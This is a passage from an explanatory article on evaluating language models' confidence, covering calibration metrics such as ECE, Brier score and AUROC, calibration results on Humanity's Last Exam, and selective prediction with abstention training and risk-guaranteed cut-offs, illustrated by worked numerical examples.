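Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings give 1.61. If three agree and the other two each have a different meaning, the entropy is 0.95. Some versions weight the samples by their token probabilities, which can make the entropy depend on length again. The larger drawback is that resampling takes much more computation, about a hundred times as much on difficult reasoning questions, according to an estimate by Han and colleagues.

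To build a probe, a tester records a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, on questions with known results and trains a small classifier to predict from them which answers are right. Kumaran and colleagues decoded the activations just before the answer and found information about confidence that neither the token probabilities nor the stated confidence fully captured. A model whose stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy may therefore still have a better internal signal.

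### Which signal works best

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) compared several signals for predicting whether the open model Qwen3-4B could solve a maths problem or should hand it to a stronger system. They scored the predictions with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the two kinds of decision and is 1 for perfect predictions. Untrained signals taken from the question alone scored at most 0.57. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, close to the 0.78 for agreement among five answers and the 0.75 for semantic entropy.

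Sampling five answers was little better than reading the probabilities of one answer. However, Yang and colleagues counted a maths problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. A signal that predicts whether any of five attempts will succeed may be worse at predicting whether the one answer a user receives is right.

Training can make a question-only signal more useful. Qwen3-4B reached 0.80 after Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward it for correctly predicting whether it could solve each problem. What models learn from such training may depend on the questions, though. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. The trained confidence followed the models' accuracy on questions similar to the training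 data, but followed the consistency of their answers on other subjects.

The difference matters for errors that a model makes consistently. If it gives the same wrong birthday in every sample, agreement is perfect and semantic entropy is zero, so neither measure flags the error. A trained signal that has only learned to predict consistency will miss it too. Yax and colleagues conclude that calibration training may not teach models to detect errors they make confidently.

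### Calibration error and its bins

To check calibration, testers usually sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the differences:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here n is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b their accuracy and conf_b their average confidence. A related measure, root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, squares each difference before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives more weight to large differences.

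Both measures depend on how the answers are binned. Wide bins can hide calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 30% confidence and 50 with 90%, and gets 60% right in each group. With a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, it is 0.30.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. They hold fewer answers, so chance makes accuracy differ from confidence even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If every answer in a bin is given with 70% confidence and has a 70% chance of being right, the expected absolute difference is about 0.04 with 100 answers, about 0.11 with ten and 0.42 with one. ECE ignores the direction of each difference, so these chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. A test of 100 questions spread over ten bins could therefore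 give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of around 0.1.

A tester can estimate this bias by simulation. Each answer is randomly marked "right" or "wrong", with the model's stated confidence as the probability of "right", and the ECE is then calculated across all the answers. Repeating this many times shows what ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same confidences and bins. Plotting accuracy against confidence shows whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, which ECE doesn't.

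### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c in each answer and the result y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c − y)².

Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. To see what produced a score, a tester can group answers that have the same confidence and split it into three terms:

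Brier score = Σ (n_k/n)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k/n)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

Group k contains n_k answers with confidence c_k and accuracy a_k, and a is the overall accuracy. The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. The second term, resolution, is subtracted and measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. It is high when the confidence levels separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are not. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall accuracy. The decomposition is only approximate if answers in the same group have different confidences.

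To calculate AUROC, a tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one. The right answer wins if its confidence is higher, and a tie counts as half a win:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number right × number wrong).

The size of the differences doesn't matter. Right answers with 51% confidence and wrong ones with 50% produce an AUROC of 1.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. One assigns 60% confidence to every answer, while the other assigns 99% to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones.

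| | Always states 60% | States 99% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.32 |
| Resolution term | 0 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The ECE of the varying model is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.366, with the two confidence levels in separate bins. If both fell in one bin from 90% to 100%, the ECE would be 0.354.

The constant model, like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a tester decide which answers to withhold. Its confidence is tied in all 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The varying model is badly overconfident, but withholding every answer below 95% confidence would remove all 40 errors and keep all 60 right answers. The constant model still has the better Brier score because the varying model's overconfidence worsens its score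 more than its perfect separation of right and wrong answers improves it.

Calibration still matters if the models decide for themselves whether to answer. With an error penalty of 3 points, the constant model would abstain on everything and score 0. The varying model would answer everything and lose an average of 0.6 points per question, even though it had the information it needed to gain 0.6. This example assumes that models act on their stated confidence, which real models may not do.

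Moon trained OLMo 3 to state calibrated confidence, but in two of three training runs it became close to the constant model, stating 29% for about 99% of its answers. Because 29% is close to its actual accuracy of about a third, its calibration and Brier score were much better than those of the original model, which had stated very high confidence almost every time. But its AUROC was 0.29 lower than that of the recalibrated P(True) scores it had been trained to reproduce.

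High agreement between a model's self-assessment and its results can be just as misleading. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked three commercial models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement. Its yes or no matched whether it answered correctly on 90.7% of questions. But it got 92.7% of the questions right, so always saying yes would have matched more often. The published figures imply that it said yes to 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong.

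Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lower agreement, at 81.9%, but it said "yes" to about 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong. Park and colleagues calculated its sensitivity (d′) as 0.95, compared with 0.68 for Gemini. They also calculated AUROC for some open models, using the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which captures differences in confidence that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show.

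A model's estimate of its overall success rate can be accurate even when it is poor at identifying which problems it can solve. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-4B that classed 82.4% of a set of maths problems as ones it could solve, close to the 81.8% it actually could. But it classed only 79.0% of the individual problems correctly, while classing them all as solvable would have been correct for 81.8%.

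### What rescaling can repair

If a model's confidence ranks answers well but is too high or too low, a tester can adjust the numbers afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers, z, by a number τ before turning them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ).

A τ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a τ below 1 makes them more extreme. Kumaran and colleagues chose the τ that gave the lowest ECE on 1,000 questions they had set aside for the purpose.

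Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability. With two options, it also preserves the order of confidence across questions, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, that order can change, which can change AUROC. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer 55% on one question and puts the other 45% on a single option. On another question, it gives its chosen answer 60% and splits the rest equally among three options. With τ = 2, the 55% becomes 53% and the 60% becomes 41%. Kumaran and colleagues treat AUROC as unaffected by scaling, which is usually a good approximation on a four-option test but is not guaranteed.

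Temperature scaling cannot repair every kind of miscalibration. On a two-option signal such as P(True), it moves confidence towards or away from 50% but never across it. In the example above, τ = 5 would turn 99% into 71% and 90% into 61%, so the model's confidence in every wrong answer would still be above 50%. Isotonic regression, which Moon used, can fit any curve that never falls as confidence rises, so it could turn the 99% into 100% and the 90% into 0%. No such adjustment can help the constant model, because all its answers would still have the same confidence as each other.

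Recalibration also needs graded questions that resemble the ones the model will face. Moon fitted a recalibration curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. Answering only when the adjusted confidence was above 75% then scored worse than always abstaining.

### How later training affects calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and produce replies that people prefer. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the further training, which made its calibration considerably worse. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2022, but adjusting a single temperature setting removed much of it.

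Moon's results for newer open models support the idea that later training mainly makes probabilities too extreme. Moon tested models after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then tested the same models after preference training on comparisons between better and worse replies. Moon used 500 multiple-choice questions and measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy.

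After preference training, overconfidence rose in all four model families, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy barely changed. After temperature scaling, the calibration errors before and after preference training differed by at most 0.015, and the AUROCs by at most 0.016. Preference training therefore made the models more confident without much reducing their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the four families used related training methods. The result concerns token probabilities, so it doesn't show how the same training affects the confidence percentages that models state in their answers.

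### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known public comparison of stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science, the humanities and other subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Each model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%. Another model, o3-mini, grades the answers, and the benchmark reports the RMS calibration error as a percentage.

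Calibration errors have fallen considerably since the benchmark appeared. The consortium reported 89 for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-5. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, updated in September 2026, the most accurate model has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39. The next two are almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The model with an error of 51 is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces the leaderboard as of May 2026.

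Much of the improvement could have happened without better self-assessment. An overconfident model's calibration error falls when the model gets more answers right, even if its stated confidence never changes. The last column of the table gives the calibration error each model would have if it stated 90% confidence on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported calibration error | Error if it always stated 90% |
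|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 87 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 44 |

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro had calibration errors only 7 to 15 points lower than they would have had by stating 90% confidence on every question. Gemini's error was about what it would have been had it stated 97% every time. The newest models are far more accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 80% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and at that accuracy, stating 90% every time would produce an error of only 10 points.

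A model's score on a calibration test can improve simply because the model knows more, which matters when calibration error feeds into a safety ranking. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes one such ranking, a Risk Index that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, including miscalibration on HLE.

As another baseline, Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, leaving the answers unchanged. For o3 this gave an error of 36, only slightly worse than the 34 from its own confidence. The older o1 had an error of 83 with its own confidence and 45 with random numbers. Han and colleagues also plotted o3's accuracy against its confidence and saw no strong relationship. Its lower error came mainly from spreading its confidence across the whole range, which lowered its average confidence.

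The choice of questions also makes models look overconfident. People reviewed contributors' questions only after several leading models had failed to answer them correctly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 70% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If the benchmark keeps only the 300 it got wrong, the model will show 70% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is largest for the models used for filtering, but later models that make similar mistakes will also look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. Any errors in the answer key increase the effect by marking right answers wrong.

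A model's confidence can rise too little as questions get easier, leaving it overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Han and colleagues found that o3's average confidence was 55% on HLE, where it got 20% right, and 84% on simple maths problems, where it got 97% right.

Recent models can be underconfident on other tasks too. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) found that on a web search benchmark, GPT-5.4 stated 25% confidence when it was right about 75% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident on the same test. If a right answer earned 1 point, an error lost 1 and abstaining scored 0, a model that acted on a stated 25% would abstain and miss out on an average of half a point per question. An overconfident model with the same calibration error would give answers that it should withhold.

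### How grading can favour one signal

AUROC depends on which answers the grader marks as right. Grading errors unrelated to confidence tend to pull every signal's AUROC towards 0.5, without systematically favouring any one signal. Santilli and colleagues proved that grading errors related to a signal can make that signal look better or worse than it is.

Answer length can affect both the grade an answer gets and the model's measured confidence in it. Many tests grade answers by how many words they share with a reference answer, and some of these measures, such as ROUGE-L F1, give long answers lower scores even when they are right. Multiplying token probabilities also gives long answers low confidence. The grades and confidence scores then match on long answers for a reason unrelated to whether the answers are right.

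Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, with half of each group short and half long. A confidence signal that only scores short answers higher than long ones has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks 10 of the 30 long right answers as wrong, the AUROC rises to 0.6, although the signal still contains no information about correctness.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect in practice when they tested eight confidence signals with seven grading methods, on four models and four datasets. Which signals were best depended on the grading method. Answer length alone competed well with proper confidence signals when the grader compared words or scored similarity in meaning numerically, but it came last when a language model judged the answers.

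Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers to see which graders to trust. The language-model judges agreed most closely with the human labels. Word-overlap scores were also sensitive to the cut-off for counting an answer as right, and the best cut-off varied between datasets. This makes results from different studies hard to compare, since one may have used a cut-off of 0.3 and another 0.5.

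A language-model judge can bias the results if the same model also produces the confidence signal. For instance, the model may give a wrong date a high P(True) and then mark that date as correct. Using a different model as the judge reduces this risk, but both models may make the same error, so testers still need to check the judge against human labels.

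## Selective prediction: error rates at a chosen share of questions answered

In selective prediction, the tester collects an answer and a confidence score for every question, then withholds the answers that score below a cut-off. Plotting the error rate among the remaining answers (risk) against the share of questions answered (coverage) for every possible cut-off gives a risk-coverage curve.

The prompt usually asks for a best answer and doesn't offer the option to abstain, because the tester needs an answer to grade for every question.

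### From ten answers to a curve

Suppose a model gives ten answers. From most to least confident, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. The table shows the risk as the tester keeps more of the answers. The last column shows the risk if all six right answers had ranked above the four wrong ones.

| Answers kept | Last answer added | Coverage | Risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
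|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | 40% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 7 | Wrong | 70% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Right | 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The risk is 0.4 at full coverage, 0.2 at half coverage and 0 at 30%. A stricter cut-off doesn't always lower the risk. Keeping four answers gives a higher risk than keeping six, because the fourth answer is wrong despite its fairly high confidence.

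The low-coverage end of a curve depends on few answers, even in a large test. At 5% coverage, a test of 1,000 questions leaves only 50 answers. Even if all 50 are right, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the true risk is 5.8%.

Tied scores cause another problem, especially when the model states its confidence as a percentage, because it may give the same figure for hundreds of answers. No cut-off can separate tied answers, so the curve should have no points between them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes a program that treated each tied answer as a separate step, which made the curve depend on the arbitrary order of tied answers. Another program let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage the scores allowed, which favoured methods with many ties at the top. The paper's corrected version keeps the risk at its last measured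 value down to zero coverage.

### The area under the curve

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed summarizing the curve by its area, known as AURC. If r_k is the risk when the tester keeps the k most confident of n answers, then

AURC = (1/n) Σ r_k.

Lower is better. The ten answers above have an AURC of 0.189. A random ranking would average 0.4, because withholding answers at random leaves the expected risk unchanged. A perfect ranking would score 0.113. It can't reach zero, because at high coverage the tester has to keep some wrong answers. For a large test with overall risk r, the perfect score is approximately

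AURC* = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

In one of Geifman and colleagues' examples, an image classifier had an error rate of about 29% at full coverage and 6% at half coverage. With perfect ranking, it would have made no errors at any coverage up to 71%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures the accuracy gap between actual and perfect ranking at each level of coverage. For the ten answers, the gap is 17 percentage points at 60% coverage and zero at 80%, which a single area under the curve doesn't show.

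AURC also mixes accuracy with ranking quality. A model that gets 80% of questions right and ranks its answers at random has an AURC of 0.20. A model that gets 40% right and ranks its answers perfectly has a worse AURC, about 0.23, even though its confidence signal identifies every error. A tester who used AURC to decide which model better recognizes its own errors would pick the wrong one.

Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking, but the result, called the excess AURC, still depends on accuracy. The formula above gives random ranking an excess AURC of about 0.31 at 60% accuracy but only 0.09 at 90%, although random ranking is equally useless in both cases.

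A further problem is that AURC gives very large weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error in first place raises the risk at every coverage, and at low coverage it is one of only a few answers. With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the area and one in last place adds 0.01. As a result, AURC can improve when accuracy and ranking both get worse:

| | Model A | Model B |
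|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors among ten answers | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.165 |

Model B is less accurate and ranks its answers worse, but it has the better AURC because its errors are not at the very top. The last row uses a replacement proposed by Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Instead of dividing the errors kept by the number of answers kept, they divide by the total number of questions, then take the area under that curve. With a as the overall accuracy,

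AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. When Traub and colleagues used it in place of AURC to compare 13 confidence scores for image classifiers, the top three changed on five of six datasets. In one case, the method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking had the better AURC because the other method made a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels. Mistakes in the answer key of a question-answering test could have the same effect, since a model may be very confident in a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

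AUGRC still combines accuracy and ranking in one number. To find out how well the signal ranks answers, a tester should report AUROC and accuracy separately. AURC or AUGRC is more useful for choosing between complete systems, when it doesn't matter whether a better score comes from accuracy or ranking.

### Where the method comes from

Chow had worked out when to reject an input if the probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked which combinations of risk and coverage a system can achieve when it has to learn from a limited number of examples. They described such a system as a pair of functions, one that classifies an input and one that accepts or rejects the classification.

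El-Yaniv and Wiener focused on the case where the system must never make an error. In their strategy, the system considers every rule that fits the training examples and answers only when all these rules agree. If the number of possible rules is finite and one of them is exactly right, the share of inputs the system rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many possible rules, there is no such guarantee. Even for simple linear classifiers, they found a case in which a system that must never err has to reject everything. Their bounds don't apply directly to language models, because nobody can assume that a model's possible answers include a perfect rule. But the bounds show why demanding almost no errors can leave a system with almost no coverage.

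Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to modern neural networks by adding a cut-off on a confidence score to a trained network, leaving the network unchanged. They compared two scores on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, the error rate was about 10% when the score was the network's highest output probability. It was more than 20% when the score was based on how much the output varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off. Language-model testers now use the same design with other confidence scores, such as semantic entropy.

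### Why coverage has to match

A model trained to abstain has one coverage and one risk, so it appears as a single point on the graph instead of a curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, use two models to show how easily such points mislead. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

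| | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers | 1% | 10% |

The first model looks better on errors and the second on accuracy. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing which answers to withhold. If the second model gave only the 5% of answers it was most confident in, it might also get 99% of them right.

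Any score over all questions has to assign a value to abstentions. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer. What Zhang and colleagues call the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. It counts an abstention the same as a right answer, so a model can improve its rate by withholding answers at random. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy puts an abstention halfway between a right answer and a wrong one.

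Matched coverage removes this problem. The tester notes how many questions the abstention-trained model answered, keeps the same number of the other system's most confident answers, and compares the two risks. If the trained model answered 727 of 1,000 questions, the tester keeps the other system's 727 most confident answers.

### Answering better or withholding better

At the same coverage, a model can have lower risk because it withholds more of its errors or because it makes fewer errors to begin with. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing the model's response to each question before and after abstention training.

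Let r₀ be the starting model's risk when it answers everything and c the coverage after training. Training corrects some answers and spoils others, and the trained model withholds some answers that the starting model got wrong. Subtracting the net corrections and the withheld errors from the original errors, then dividing by the number of questions answered, gives

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

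G_ans, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of abstentions on questions the starting model got wrong.

Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. An outside selector withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, so G_dis is 80%. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 23%. A model trained to abstain might also withhold 30 answers, including 24 that the starting model got wrong, and correct five more errors than it introduces among the 70 questions it still answers. Its risk would be lower, at 11/70 or 16%, even though it is no better than the selector at deciding when to abstain.

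Zhang and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones, and scores abstentions in between. They applied it to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each on three sets of factual questions. They then applied outside selectors to the same models without TruthRL training, at the same coverage. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and question set. The figure for random withholding follows from the published risks and coverages.

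| Who decides what to withhold | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 55% | 0 |
| Selector using average token log-probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Selector using P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Selector using semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| The model trained with TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

TruthRL, the model trained to abstain, and the selector using semantic entropy were about equally good at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. TruthRL had a lower average risk because it answered more questions correctly. A tester who had compared TruthRL only with token probabilities would have concluded that it was much better at recognizing its errors, because token probabilities were hardly better than chance.

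The two figures of about 84% are not quite equivalent. G_dis counts an abstention as correct if the starting model answered that question wrong. TruthRL's training also improved the model's answers, so the trained model might have answered some of those questions correctly, but the number is unknown because it abstained. G_dis also depends on how hard the questions are. On PopQA, one of the starting models got about 80% of questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would give a G_dis of about 80%.

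### Training for accuracy alone

If the advantage comes from better answers, ordinary training for accuracy followed by an outside selector should work equally well. Zhang and colleagues call this combination TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". During accuracy training, a right answer earned +1 and anything else −1, so the model had no reason to abstain. The selector then withheld the least confident answers.

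They compared TAPS with three methods that train models to abstain: TruthRL, R-Tuning, which uses supervised examples, and UCPO, which uses reinforcement learning. In the table, both selectors use a probe, and each row compares results at the same coverage. The TruthRL row shows the version trained with no reward or penalty for abstaining.

| Method | Risk of the abstention-trained model | Risk of the starting model with a selector | Risk of TAPS |
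|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A selector on the untrained starting model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TAPS had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Across all 27, its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. All of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where TAPS was 5.1 points better. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points worse. TAPS is therefore a strong baseline, but these results don't show that it is generally better than the best abstention training.

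TAPS also gives the tester a full curve from one trained model. TruthRL's coverage was hard to adjust even by retraining, and its three versions had coverage within 5 points of each other in eight of the nine settings. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, the probe could lower coverage further but couldn't recover the answers the model had withheld. At low coverage, this combination sometimes did better than TAPS on two of the three question sets, so abstention training may have a benefit that the main comparison doesn't show.

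Training a model for accuracy can weaken the signals used to decide which answers to withhold. The training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but the AUROC of signals such as P(True) and semantic entropy often fell considerably on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes held up better because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe after training. AURC still improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and signal, including many where AUROC fell. A tester who looked only at AURC would have missed that the models' confidence had become less informative.

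An overly lenient automatic grader is unlikely to explain the low risks. On 300 answers that people also graded, it agreed with them 91% of the time and accepted only one answer that it shouldn't have. Most of its mistakes were marking right answers as wrong.

### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

A developer may want to promise that at most 5% of a system's answers will be wrong. Choosing the cut-off at which the test set shows a risk of 5% isn't enough, because the true risk could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced an algorithm for deep networks that chooses a cut-off with a stated probability of keeping the true risk below a target. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a similar procedure for language models:

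1. Choose a target risk α, an acceptable probability of failure δ, and a list of K possible cut-offs.
2. Collect answers and confidence scores for a separate set of calibration questions, then grade the answers.
3. For each cut-off, count the n answers it would accept and the w wrong ones among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true risk, allowing each cut-off a failure probability of δ/K.
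5. Use the most lenient cut-off whose bound is no higher than α. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of b that solves

Σ C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/K,

with the sum running from j = 0 to w. If the true risk were b, a result with w errors or fewer would occur with probability only δ/K.

Suppose 300 calibration answers pass a cut-off and six of them are wrong, an observed risk of 2%. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the risk is about 3.9% if the tester considered only this cut-off. If the tester considered twenty, dividing δ by K = 20 raises the bound to about 5.5%, and the cut-off fails a 5% target. The division is necessary because a tester who tries many cut-offs is likely to find one that looks good by luck.

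Strict risk targets require many graded answers. If a tester tries twenty cut-offs and finds no errors, they need 117 accepted answers to guarantee a risk of at most 5% and 597 to guarantee at most 1%. Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it needs 1,199 error-free answers for the 5% target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed that a network can meet such guarantees and still answer a useful share of inputs. On ImageNet, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. On an easier set of small images with a 1% target, coverage was 79% and the error rate on separate test images was 0.92%.

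The guarantee assumes the calibration and future questions come from the same source. Dong and Shinnou state this as exchangeability, meaning the order of the questions carries no information, but their proof also treats the questions as independent. A calibration set with ten rewordings of each question would violate independence, since one gap in the model's knowledge could produce ten errors. The model and its settings must also stay the same, so an update requires a new calibration.

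Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average risk over all accepted answers. A system with a 5% limit could be wrong on 2% of its history answers and 20% of its medical ones, if few enough of its answers are medical. The guarantee also depends on how the grader defines an error, so the true risk can exceed the limit if the grader accepts wrong answers.

A tester should follow the theorem in Dong and Shinnou's paper, not its pseudocode. The pseudocode omits the division by K and takes the possible cut-offs from the calibration data, so the proof does not apply to it.

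### Using the cut-off on different questions

Moon tested what happens when the source of the questions changes. The external threshold in this study gave a model's forced answer only when its recalibrated P(True) was above t. Moon gave t points for an abstention and 0 for an error, so always abstaining scored t. The gain over always abstaining is then

coverage × (accuracy of the answers − t).

When the recalibration used graded questions from the same mix as the test, the external threshold scored higher than always abstaining at all three values of t. The table gives averages over 12 model versions.

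| Threshold t | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers | Gain over always-abstain | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 46% | 71% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 89% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At t = 0.75, the external threshold achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain, even under these favourable conditions. A small drop in its accuracy would have made answering worse than abstaining.

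When Moon applied a threshold chosen on TriviaQA to PopQA, the result at t = 0.75 was worse than always abstaining. The model answered 29% of the questions, and fewer than 75% of those answers were right. A threshold chosen on PopQA was too strict for TriviaQA, so the model withheld answers worth giving. At t = 0.5, it still did better than when it was told to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

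A likely reason is that the same P(True) corresponds to different accuracies on the two sets. If answers with a raw score of 0.9 are right 80% of the time on TriviaQA but 60% on PopQA, a curve fitted on TriviaQA will convert that score to 0.8 on both, and the answers will pass a threshold of t = 0.75. The finite-sample guarantee would not have prevented this, because it applies only to questions like those in the calibration set.

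Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a similar problem with a stronger selector. They used 8,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions to train an add-on to Qwen3-14B that predicts whether a proposed answer is right. They calibrated this selector and the original model's P(True) on TriviaQA, then compared their results, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On new TriviaQA questions, the trained selector had higher coverage than P(True) (30.9% versus 20.2%) and lower risk (14.5% versus 23.0%).

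On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the trained selector had a risk of 43%, lower than P(True)'s 64%. But it still scored worse than abstaining on every question. At the threshold of 0.65, 46% of its answers were wrong, and answering improves the score only if fewer than 35% are wrong.

The selector's ranking transferred better than its cut-off. On NQ-Open its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.65 for P(True), so it could still separate many right answers from wrong ones. A tester who fixes the coverage can use that ranking without the old cut-off, but needs graded answers from the new set to apply a stated threshold.

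Strict grading explains some of the poor result. Terven and colleagues marked an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer exactly, apart from minor differences in formatting. When they reviewed 150 replies, they found 40 right answers that this method had marked as wrong. Correcting the reviewed replies raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, with an interval that included zero. The selector may have roughly matched always abstaining, but the study gives no good evidence that it did better.

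### A signal the model may not use

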